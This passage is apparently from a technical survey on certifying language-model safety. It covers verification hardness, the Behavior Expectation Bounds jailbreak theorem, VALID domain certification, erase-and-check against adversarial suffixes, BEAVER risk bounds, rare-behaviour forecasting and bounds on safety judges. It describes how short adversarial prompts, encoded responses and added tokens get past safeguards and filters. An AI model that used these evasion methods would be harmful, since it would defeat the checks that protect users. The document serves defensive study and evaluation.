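None of these undecidability results applies to a deployed model. Its context window limits the length of the prompt and response, and its numbers have a fixed number of bits, so an algorithm could in principle settle the claim by trying every prompt. The relevant result is the hardness of the bounded problem, which concerns the worst case. The proofs use encoders built to check tilings, and a trained model may be easier to analyse. But even the small vision transformers in the 2026 verification competition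 were hard to verify when each pixel could barely change. Large language models have billions of parameters, and a claim about every prompt isn't limited to small changes to one input.

If the model always picks the most likely token, running a bad prompt once confirms that it is bad. Feng and Stiller prove that certifying a whole domain in this case is co-NP-complete, meaning that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. If responses are random, even confirming a bad prompt can be hard, because q(p) may be only just above τ. Deciding exactly whether it exceeds τ means counting the random outcomes that lead to harm, a problem like counting satisfying assignments. Clear violations are still easy to confirm. If τ is 1% and a prompt elicits the behaviour 5% of the time, a few hundred responses are enough to show it.

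Feng and Stiller also find a kind of transformer for which certification takes only polynomial time. It always picks the more likely of two possible outputs, and each token attends to only a few of its neighbours until a single attention head at the end combines the whole text. The verifier can then search all prompts piece by piece, as a route planner finds the shortest path without listing every route. The problem becomes co-NP-complete again with just two layers that each attend to the whole text, and current language models have dozens of such layers.

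### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Hardness results don't show whether the all-prompts claim is true for a given model. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that the claim is false for a wide range of models, including ones trained to behave well. In their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, they score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for a behaviour such as politeness, and study the average score of the model's next sentence.

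The central assumption is that the model's distribution over texts is a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ represents a badly behaved writer, P₊ represents a well-behaved one, and α is the small weight on P₋ before the model receives any text. One motivation is that training data comes from many sources, some polite and some toxic, and a model that predicts text has to infer which kind of source the text came from.

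A prompt s is evidence about the writer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bad component writes the next sentence are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose α is one in a billion, and each sentence of the prompt is 100 times more likely to come from P₋ than from P₊. Five such sentences multiply the odds of P₋ by 10¹⁰, from one in a billion to ten to one. The next sentence then comes from P₋, the bad component, with probability 91%.

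The theorem needs two more assumptions. The bad component must have an average score of at most some γ below zero after every prompt. The components must also stay distinguishable: in texts written by P₋, each new sentence must raise ln(P₋/P₊) by more than β on average, however long the text already is. Under these assumptions, a prompt of

(1/β)·(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score below γ + ε.

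The formula follows from the odds between the two components. Over n-sentence prompts drawn from P₋, ln(P₋/P₊) averages more than βn, so at least one prompt has a ratio P₋/P₊ above e^(βn). If n is chosen so that e^(βn) = 4/(αε), the good component's weight after that prompt is at most ε/4, which is too small to raise the average score by more than ε.

Because the required prompt length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, reducing α does little to protect a model. For two behaviours of the Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of between one and seven sentences. Training that made α a million times smaller would add at most three sentences. Generating 1,000 responses and keeping the best-scoring one would add less than two. Placing a fixed instruction to behave well before the user's text helps more, because the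 required prompt length grows in proportion to the length of the instruction.

Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat in its place, fine-tuned to make disagreeable statements. They then fed the copy's sentences to the original model. The original's responses became more like the copy's, and its behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the length they estimated from the fitted curve. The default instruction to behave well delayed the deterioration by about one sentence.

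This is good evidence that a few sentences can shift a chat model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's assumptions, because the values of α and β come from the stand-in, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. The behaviours were also mild (disagreeableness and opposition to immigration), and the score covers only the next sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that the same method would produce, say, a long set of correct instructions for making a weapon.

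The theorem's key assumption is that one component of the mixture keeps behaving badly after any text. Assuming a mixture alone adds nothing, since any distribution can be split into two parts. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence with probability one in a million, whatever came before. Prompting can't misalign this model, although its bad behaviour never disappears. The theorem doesn't apply to it, because a component of weight α that wrote only bad sentences would give a run of n bad sentences a probability of at least α, however large n is. In this model the probability is 10⁻⁶ⁿ, which falls below any fixed positive α as n grows.

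Wolf and colleagues conclude that alignment which reduces a behaviour without removing it isn't safe against adversarial prompts. That follows if what remains is a persistent character that the right text can bring out, but not if it consists of isolated slips. A persistent character is plausible in a model trained only to predict text, since a rude author tends to stay rude. Further training might teach a chat model not to treat the user's words as evidence about its own character, in which case the odds formula would no longer describe the model. Whether current training does this has to be tested, but the Llama experiment suggests that training in 2023 didn't fully do it.

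A finite context window weakens the theorem in principle, because the required prompt may not fit. Wolf and colleagues mention length limits as a possible safeguard. In practice, for a limit to work, it would have to be very short, or α would have to be far smaller than the estimates above, which range from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹³. A prompt of 1,000 tokens holds about 50 sentences, and with β = 5, some prompt of that length multiplies the odds by at least e²⁵⁰, or more than 10¹⁰⁸. Even a short limit isn't necessarily safe, because the formula gives a length that is always sufficient, and a well-chosen prompt may need less.

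### Claims that hold by construction

The theorem is about a model with fixed weights that answers the user directly. If developers put other software between the model and the user, some claims about all prompts become easy to prove. Feng and Stiller give the simplest example, a filter that runs the oracle on every response and replaces any flagged one with a fixed safe text. The elicitation probability is then zero for all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts.

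The proof takes one line, but it covers only what the oracle recognises. An attacker can ask for the response in a code that the oracle doesn't decode. A guarantee for the filtered model therefore depends on a guarantee for the oracle, which is just as hard to get as one for the original model if the oracle is itself a large neural network.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use a different check, which needs no list of harmful responses. Their aim is to keep a specialised system on topic, such as a health chatbot that shouldn't help with tax fraud. Alongside the main model L, they train a small guide model G from scratch on text from the permitted domain only. Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows:

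1. Draw a response y of N tokens from L, given the user's prompt x.
2. Compute L(y|x), the probability that L gives this response after x, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives it with no prompt at all.
3. If L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·G(y), return y. Otherwise, reject it and draw again.
4. After T rejections, abstain.

The number k sets how far the main model may exceed the guide per token. For any response y, VALID then guarantees that

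P[the system returns y] ≤ 2^(kN)·T·G(y) for every prompt x.

To see why, fix a prompt x and a response y. If y fails the test in step 3, the system never returns it. If y passes, a single draw produces it with probability L(y|x), which the test guarantees is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). With up to T draws, the system returns y with probability at most T·2^(kN)·G(y). This bound doesn't depend on x because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input, so no jailbreak can change it.

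Suppose k = 5, T = 1 and a response has 50 tokens. If the response is off topic and the guide gives its tokens an average probability of 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand, the bound is 2²⁵⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁵. If the response is on topic and its tokens average 2⁻³, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰, which is above 1 and so restricts nothing. This is intended, because the system should remain free to give on-topic answers.

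Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of the off-topic test texts in each domain had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. The medical system's main model had 8 billion parameters and its guide had 184 million. To measure the loss in performance, they used PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, and counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly and VALID accepted the reference answer. The score was 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% when every off-topic test response had to have a bound of at most 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

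These certificates cover every prompt but not every off-topic response. Nobody can list all the forbidden responses, so Emde and colleagues took the highest bound over a finite test set, and an off-topic response outside that set might have a higher bound.

The larger gap is between bounding the probability of one response and bounding the probability of all forbidden responses. An attacker succeeds with any forbidden response, so the elicitation probability is the sum of their probabilities, which can be large even if each one is tiny. Suppose a harmful answer has 30 places where either of two synonyms would do, giving about a billion versions. If the probability of each version is bounded by 10⁻¹⁰, the bound on their total is about 0.1. With 40 such places, it is above 1.

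Adding VALID's bound over all forbidden responses of N tokens gives

2^(kN)·T·G(F),

where G(F) is the probability that the guide itself writes a forbidden response of that length. In the medical experiment, k = 5.35 separated on-topic from off-topic texts best. Even with k = 5, the factor for 50 tokens is 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵. The total is therefore below one in a million only if the guide writes forbidden responses with probability below 10⁻⁸¹. That may be true of a guide that has read nothing but medical text, but no feasible number of samples could confirm it.

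The same gap affects a calculation by Emde and colleagues. They suggest that a system with ten requests a second needs a bound of about 10⁻⁹ to keep off-topic responses from a given set to about one a year. This bound is enough for a single response, since the system handles about 300 million requests a year. But if the set contains 1,000 responses, each with that bound, the guarantee allows about 300 off-topic responses a year.

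Another limitation of VALID is that it checks only the topic of a response, so the guide can't distinguish good medical advice from dangerous advice in similar words. The guide also doesn't take the question into account. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that may answer "Once a year" when a user asks how often a tax report is due. The same answer would pass if the user had asked how often to shower. They suggest training the main model to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the guide has more of the context.

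### Guarantees for limited edits to a prompt

Many attacks on defences that check prompts instead of responses take a harmful request that a safety filter would catch and add text that makes the filter miss it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues found in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that an automated search needed only 12 added tokens to reduce one filter's detection rate to zero. Their defence, erase-and-check, gives a guarantee against all additions up to a chosen length d.

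In the simplest version, the attacker adds tokens only at the end. The system runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with up to d tokens removed from the end, and it rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. When an attacker adds at most d tokens to a request P, one of these versions is P itself. So if the filter flags P on its own, the system rejects P with any suffix of at most d tokens. This is the reverse check described earlier for certifying inputs as they arrive.

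The check covers all 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes with 21 runs of the filter when d = 20. It needs many more runs when the attacker has more freedom, as the table shows for a prompt that is 100 tokens long when the filter receives it.

| What the attacker may add | What the system erases | Filter runs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | 1,811 |
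| Up to 6 tokens in separate places | Every set of up to 6 tokens | 1.3 billion |

In the experiments, erasing every set of up to six tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, even with a small, fast filter and mostly short prompts.

The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful requests. It was 92% on 520 requests when Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a smaller classifier they trained for the task. This is a nested claim, with edits in place of a norm ball: for a share of harmful requests, every permitted edit leads to rejection. The share is estimated from a sample, so 120 detections out of 120 are still consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5% at 95% confidence.

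The certified rate doesn't fall as d grows, but harmless prompts are more likely to be rejected, because each shortened version is another chance for a false alarm. For instance, "How do I kill a frozen program?" loses its innocent ending after a few deletions. With d = 20 and additions only at the end, the system still accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with the trained classifier. Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of the attacks they tried, but it has no guarantee, because it may skip the shortened prompt that removes exactly the attacker's additions.

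The guarantee covers only attacks that add text to a request the filter already recognises as harmful. It doesn't cover rephrasing the request, translating it or spreading it over several messages. With Llama 2, the filter missed 8% of harmful requests even without a suffix.

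## Statistical guarantees over distributions of prompts

A claim about typical prompts is weaker than a claim about every prompt, but testers can check it by sampling. It involves two separate draws. A prompt p arrives from some distribution D, and then the model draws a response to it. If q(p) is the elicitation probability of p, the chance that a random prompt gets a flagged response is

E[q(p)], where p comes from D.

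This average doesn't show how the risk is spread over prompts. Suppose the average is 1% for two models. Model A gives a harmful response to every prompt 1% of the time. Model B always gives a harmful response to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. A test that draws one response to each of 1,000 prompts finds about ten failures for either model. But someone who sends Model A the same prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful response, whatever the prompt. Repeating a prompt makes no difference with Model B, but anyone who finds a prompt that causes a harmful response can share it with others, who will get a harmful response every time they use it.

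Drawing many responses per prompt distinguishes the two models, but it doesn't increase the number of prompts tested. If testers draw 1,000 responses to each of 100 prompts and all 100,000 are harmless, almost 3% of prompts could still cause harm every time, by the zero-failure rule for 100 samples.

A more informative claim limits the share of risky prompts:

P[q(p) > τ] ≤ s, where p comes from D.

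This claim resembles the nested claims about norm balls, except that the model's possible responses replace the inputs in a ball. To check it, testers must first bound q(p) for individual prompts.

### Bounds for one fixed prompt

The usual method is to sample responses to the prompt and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval. If none of them is harmful, the lower limit is zero. Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower limit by using the probability the model computes for each token, which the usual method ignores. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response. For example, a harmful response of 20 tokens, each with probability one half, has probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. It would take about a million samples to see this response once, but anyone who has the text can calculate its probability directly. The sum of the probabilities of all the different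 harmful responses found is a guaranteed lower bound on q(p).

Harmful responses are difficult to find. Nazeri and colleagues collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless example responses and average the model's internal activations over each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. Their search then extends partial responses that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction. If a partial response is already harmful, the search counts all its continuations as harmful, because nothing written afterwards makes it harmless. The bound still holds if the direction is poorly chosen, but it is weaker.

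In the experiments, each method could generate about 1,000 tokens. Sampling found no harmful responses, so its lower bound on their probability was zero and its upper bound was between 4% and 28%. The search usually found some, giving lower bounds from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶. The smallest of these bounds have no practical meaning, since a response with probability 10⁻³⁴ will almost certainly never appear. In several experiments the oracle was a list of three words, so a response that merely mentioned one of them counted as harmful.

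A lower bound can prove that a prompt is risky but never that it is safe. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, add an upper bound by keeping track of all the probability they haven't examined. Their verifier, BEAVER, always works on the most probable unresolved text. If the text is a complete response, the oracle judges it. If it is only partial, one run of the network gives the probabilities of all its continuations. At any moment,

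probability of confirmed violations ≤ q(p) ≤ probability of confirmed violations + undecided probability.

Suppose a user asks a model for a customer's address, and the oracle flags any response that contains it. We treat the address as a single token to keep the tree small. The first run gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.60 and "It's" 0.30, and many other openings share the remaining 0.10. After "Sorry", the model stops with probability 0.75 and continues with "but" with probability 0.25. After "It's", it writes "private" with probability 0.6 and the address with probability 0.4. It stops after either one.

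| Run | Text extended (probability) | Safe | Violating | Undecided | Bounds on q(p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty response (1.00) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" (0.60) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 to 0.55 |
| 3 | "It's" (0.30) | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 to 0.55 |
| 4 | "It's private" (0.18) | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 to 0.37 |
| 5 | "Sorry, but" (0.15) | 0.63 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 to 0.37 |
| 6 | "It's" and the address (0.12) | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.37 |

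After six runs, the probability that the model reveals the address is provably between 12% and 37%. If the limit τ is 10%, the prompt is risky. This verdict has no confidence level because BEAVER calculates the probabilities instead of estimating them from samples.

Real vocabularies have around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps only the most probable continuations and counts the rest as undecided. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier of this kind can extend every partial response above a given probability in fewer runs than BEAVER.

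The BEAVER paper compares BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On the task of avoiding toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky with less than a quarter of the runs. It also beat the paper's implementation of the method of Nazeri and colleagues when both had the same budget for each prompt. For one model, BEAVER proved 47 of 50 toxicity prompts risky, while that implementation proved 20.

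These comparisons use a limit of 10%, which suits a method that examines the most likely responses first. Much smaller limits are harder to verify because too much probability remains undecided. On a code-writing task, lowering the probability at which BEAVER stops from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of runs per prompt from 219 to 6,126 but narrowed the average gap between the bounds only from 0.39 to 0.15. If that trend continued, halving the gap again would take about 12 times as many runs. This method is therefore far from able to prove that a model misbehaves less than once in a million responses, unless the model's responses are very predictable.

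### From 300 prompts to a share of all prompts

To make a claim about a distribution, Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 prompts from it at random, run BEAVER on each and count how many it proves risky. From that count they compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the share of the whole distribution that BEAVER would prove risky. The verdict on each prompt is a proof, so the only statistical uncertainty comes from which prompts they drew.

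Each of the three distributions combines ordinary requests with system prompts designed to weaken the model's safeguards. The privacy requests ask for email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a failed company's emails. A response violates the property if it contains any of 3,294 known addresses. The code requests ask the model to continue a program just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and the toxicity requests ask it to finish a sentence. The table gives the lower 95% limit on the share of risky prompts, those with a violation probability above 10%.

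| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

For all five models, at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky. The paper's introduction applies this figure to all three tasks, but its results support it only for privacy.

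BEAVER leaves some prompts undecided, so the upper ends of the intervals don't limit how many prompts are truly risky. For the smallest model, it found 103 of the 300 code prompts risky and 54 safe, and left 143 undecided. The risky share of that sample could be anywhere from 34% to 82%. The certificates are much better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe.

Several choices narrow what the numbers mean:

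- **Length.** Responses stop after 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other tasks. The number of possible responses grows so fast with length that Wadhwa and colleagues leave longer ones to future work.
- **Sampling settings.** The certificates cover the model's unmodified probabilities. With settings that favour likely tokens, as many deployed models use, the number of code prompts proved safe for the smallest model rose from 53 to 189, while the number proved risky barely changed.
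- **Oracle.** The toxicity oracle is a trained classifier, and the certificate counts its mistakes as correct judgments.
- **Prompt distribution.** The privacy distribution consists of 10,000 prompts, made from 50 requests and 200 hostile contexts for each. The 42% applies to those 10,000, and a distribution of ordinary customer questions could give a very different figure.

Reasoning models add a third random draw, the chain of reasoning they write before the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten code prompts and bounded the answer's risk separately for each chain. For one model, nine of the ten prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. For the other, 49% of the chains whose draft code passed the oracle led to a risky answer. In the cases they inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, so reading the chain would not have revealed the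 problem.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small test

A test set typically has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a deployed model may receive billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to extrapolate from the test set to deployment. Even when every response in a test is harmless, some prompts are more likely than others to elicit a harmful one. The highest of these elicitation probabilities in the test may indicate how high they will go in a larger set.

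Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which serves as a forecast for the worst of n prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q into a score ψ = −ln(−ln q). They assume that for high scores, the share S(ψ) of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the forecast:

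ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory shows that the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel shape, gives the straight line.

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. Under the formula, each additional tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The worst of 10,000 prompts should have an elicitation probability of about 0.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 2%.

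To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful response, which takes a single run per prompt. Using 900 prompts, they forecast the highest risk among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Over all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that accurate, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

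Because a fixed response is only one of many harmful ones, they also ran a smaller experiment that sampled responses and checked them for useful instructions. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across n prompts, which can be high even if no single prompt is very effective.

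The forecasts are not confidence bounds, because they depend on the assumed shape of the tail. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 belongs to an unusual group that always elicits the behaviour. A test with 900 prompts has a 91% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest scores would give no evidence that the group exists. A deployment with 90,000 prompts would contain about nine. If none of the 900 test prompts elicits the behaviour, then without assumptions about the tail we can conclude only that at most about 0.33% of prompts always elicit it, or about 300 in 90,000.

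Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They suggest using past traffic or a small trial release to make this more plausible, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Monitoring would help with gradual changes in the distribution, since developers could refit the tail as new prompts arrive.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

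The forecasts use a sample of real or realistic prompts. If D is given by a formula, testers can also generate prompts that make a rare failure more likely. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study how to estimate the probability of a rare output, which they call low probability estimation. Their models always pick the most likely token, so only the prompt is random. They estimate how often a small model outputs a particular token after prompts drawn from each of eight simple distributions, which choose every token of the prompt independently. They used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

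The first of the two approaches compared is importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that favours the target. If none of the sampled prompts triggers the target, the estimate is zero.

Activation extrapolation can work without finding such a prompt. One version splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from each prompt with the second part from every prompt. Suppose each part gives a number, the target appears when the two numbers add up to more than 5, and three prompts give the pairs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). None of these pairs adds up to more than 5, but combining the 3 from the first pair with the 3 from the second gives 6. One of the nine combinations succeeds, so the estimate is 1/9. With 65,536 prompts, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is reliable only if the parts are independent. If a high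 value in one part always comes with a low value in the other, the target may never appear.

Importance sampling was usually more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is much like ordinary adversarial training, which only corrects failures that someone can find.

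*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to a language model's activations. This is the staged search that Webb and colleagues used on image classifiers. Parulekar and Liu fit a distribution to the activations of ordinary prompts, then move step by step towards activations that produce the target. This avoids assuming that the two parts are independent, but the result is only as accurate as the fitted distribution.

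Which method is best depends on how heavily one penalises underestimates. Wu and Hilton score an estimate e of a true probability t by

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1.

If t is 10⁻⁶, the penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under penalties like this, recombining activations can beat splitting because recombining tends to overestimate. When both kinds of error were penalized about equally, splitting did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on a two-layer model. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known answers. Parulekar and Liu point out that nobody would have those answers in deployment, and they propose a score that stays finite at zero.

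Neither paper gives a confidence bound, and both study a single output token from models with at most four layers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to full responses to a fixed prompt, sampling from unsafe versions of the model and reweighting the results. On most requests in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. This comparison can't check estimates of probabilities far below one in 10,000, because 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful response.

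### Bounding the errors of a safety judge

All these methods rely on an oracle to recognise harm. For long responses the oracle is usually another language model, called a judge. Developers can bound a judge's error rate by testing it on fresh labelled responses, but if labelled data are scarce, they may want to use all of them for training. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives a bound from the training data instead, by limiting how much information training can store in the judge.

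They start from an existing safety judge and train only a small update to it. If the update takes K bits to describe, including some overhead, there are at most 2ᴷ possible judges. As when developers compare many candidates on one sample, the bound has to allow for all of them. A simple version says that with probability at least 1 − β,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2n)),

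where n is the number of labelled examples. Lamb and colleagues use a tighter PAC-Bayes bound, which likewise charges for the length of the description.

One of their updates stores a 2-bit number for each of 32 layers and a shared 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. With overhead, K is 91. At 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.20 for 792 examples and 0.01 for 300,567. For a standard update of 800,000 bits, the term would be 0.96 even with the larger set, so the bound would be almost uninformative.

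For the larger set, BeaverTails, the method guarantees an error rate of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on which of the five tested judges is used. Measured error rates are 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher with the very small updates than with standard updates.

The judge's error rate is an average over both harmful and harmless responses. If only one response in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that labels every response safe has an error rate of 0.1% but misses every harmful one. A bound on the error rate therefore can't replace measuring recall, the share of harmful responses that the judge flags.

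The guarantee also requires future responses to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Lamb and colleagues say that, in practice, the monitored model's weights, sampling settings and system prompt must stay the same, as must the distribution of user prompts. The prompts may include attacks, but new kinds of attack would change their distribution. After such a change, developers need a labelled sample from the new distribution to recompute the bound.

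### Certifying generation with a guardrail

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a complete system instead of a judge. A guardrail model checks each statement as the language model finishes it. If the statement looks unsafe, the system deletes it and generates another. If generation gets stuck, the system randomly changes the model's internal state to produce more varied text.

Kang and colleagues certify the system by running it on a calibration set of prompts. The guardrail gives each response a risk score between 0 and 1, and concentration inequalities turn the average score into an upper bound on the expected score. For instance, if the average is 0.02 over 500 prompts, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.038. They can also test several settings at once by dividing the allowed chance of error among the settings, then keep those whose risk is below a chosen limit.

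Kang and colleagues state their theorem as a bound on the risk of a response to a given prompt. However, the proof applies the inequalities to an average over prompts, so it bounds only the average risk. Even if that average is low, a few prompts could elicit harmful responses every time.

The same guardrail both steers the system and scores it. If the guardrail fails to recognise some kind of harm, the system leaves that harm in its responses and the certificate counts it as safe. On two benchmarks of harmful requests, the system had the lowest scores of the six methods compared, even when the requests included text meant to defeat the language model's safeguards. The attacks targeted only the language model, so the results don't cover an attacker who also adapts to the guardrail. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new user queries or attack strategies may undermine safety after deployment.

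### What published safeguard tests cover

Developers report safety tests in the system cards that accompany new models, and outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test safeguards. The scope of a result depends on how testers chose their prompts. According to Jones and colleagues, standard practice is to run a set of evaluation prompts and check whether any output shows the unwanted behaviour.

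Suppose a developer tests 1,000 harmful requests, draws one response to each and finds no harmful responses. If the requests are a random sample from some distribution, the average elicitation probability on that distribution is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. If a service receives a billion prompts a day and one in 10,000 is such a request, this bound allows up to 300 harmful responses a day. If the developer wrote the requests by hand or took them from a public benchmark, the bound applies only to an imagined population of similar requests.

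Red teams actively search for failures. A single success disproves the claim that no prompt causes a failure. If they find none, the result covers only what those testers tried on that version of the system in the time they had. It doesn't give a failure probability, because they chose each prompt in light of earlier responses instead of drawing it from a fixed distribution. It can still be strong evidence that failures are hard to find, especially if the testers were skilled and had plenty of time. But people used the Go program KataGo for about three years before a trained adversary exposed its cyclic weakness.

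A result from attacking a model behind filters doesn't carry over to the model alone, so it is weak evidence about an open-weight release, where users can remove the filters. Wadhwa and colleagues propose that the documentation for open-weight models include a certified share of risky prompts, along with the oracle and prompt distribution used to calculate it. Anyone who adopts the model could then repeat the calculation with prompts from their own application. For closed models, only the developer can do this, because BEAVER needs next-token probabilities.
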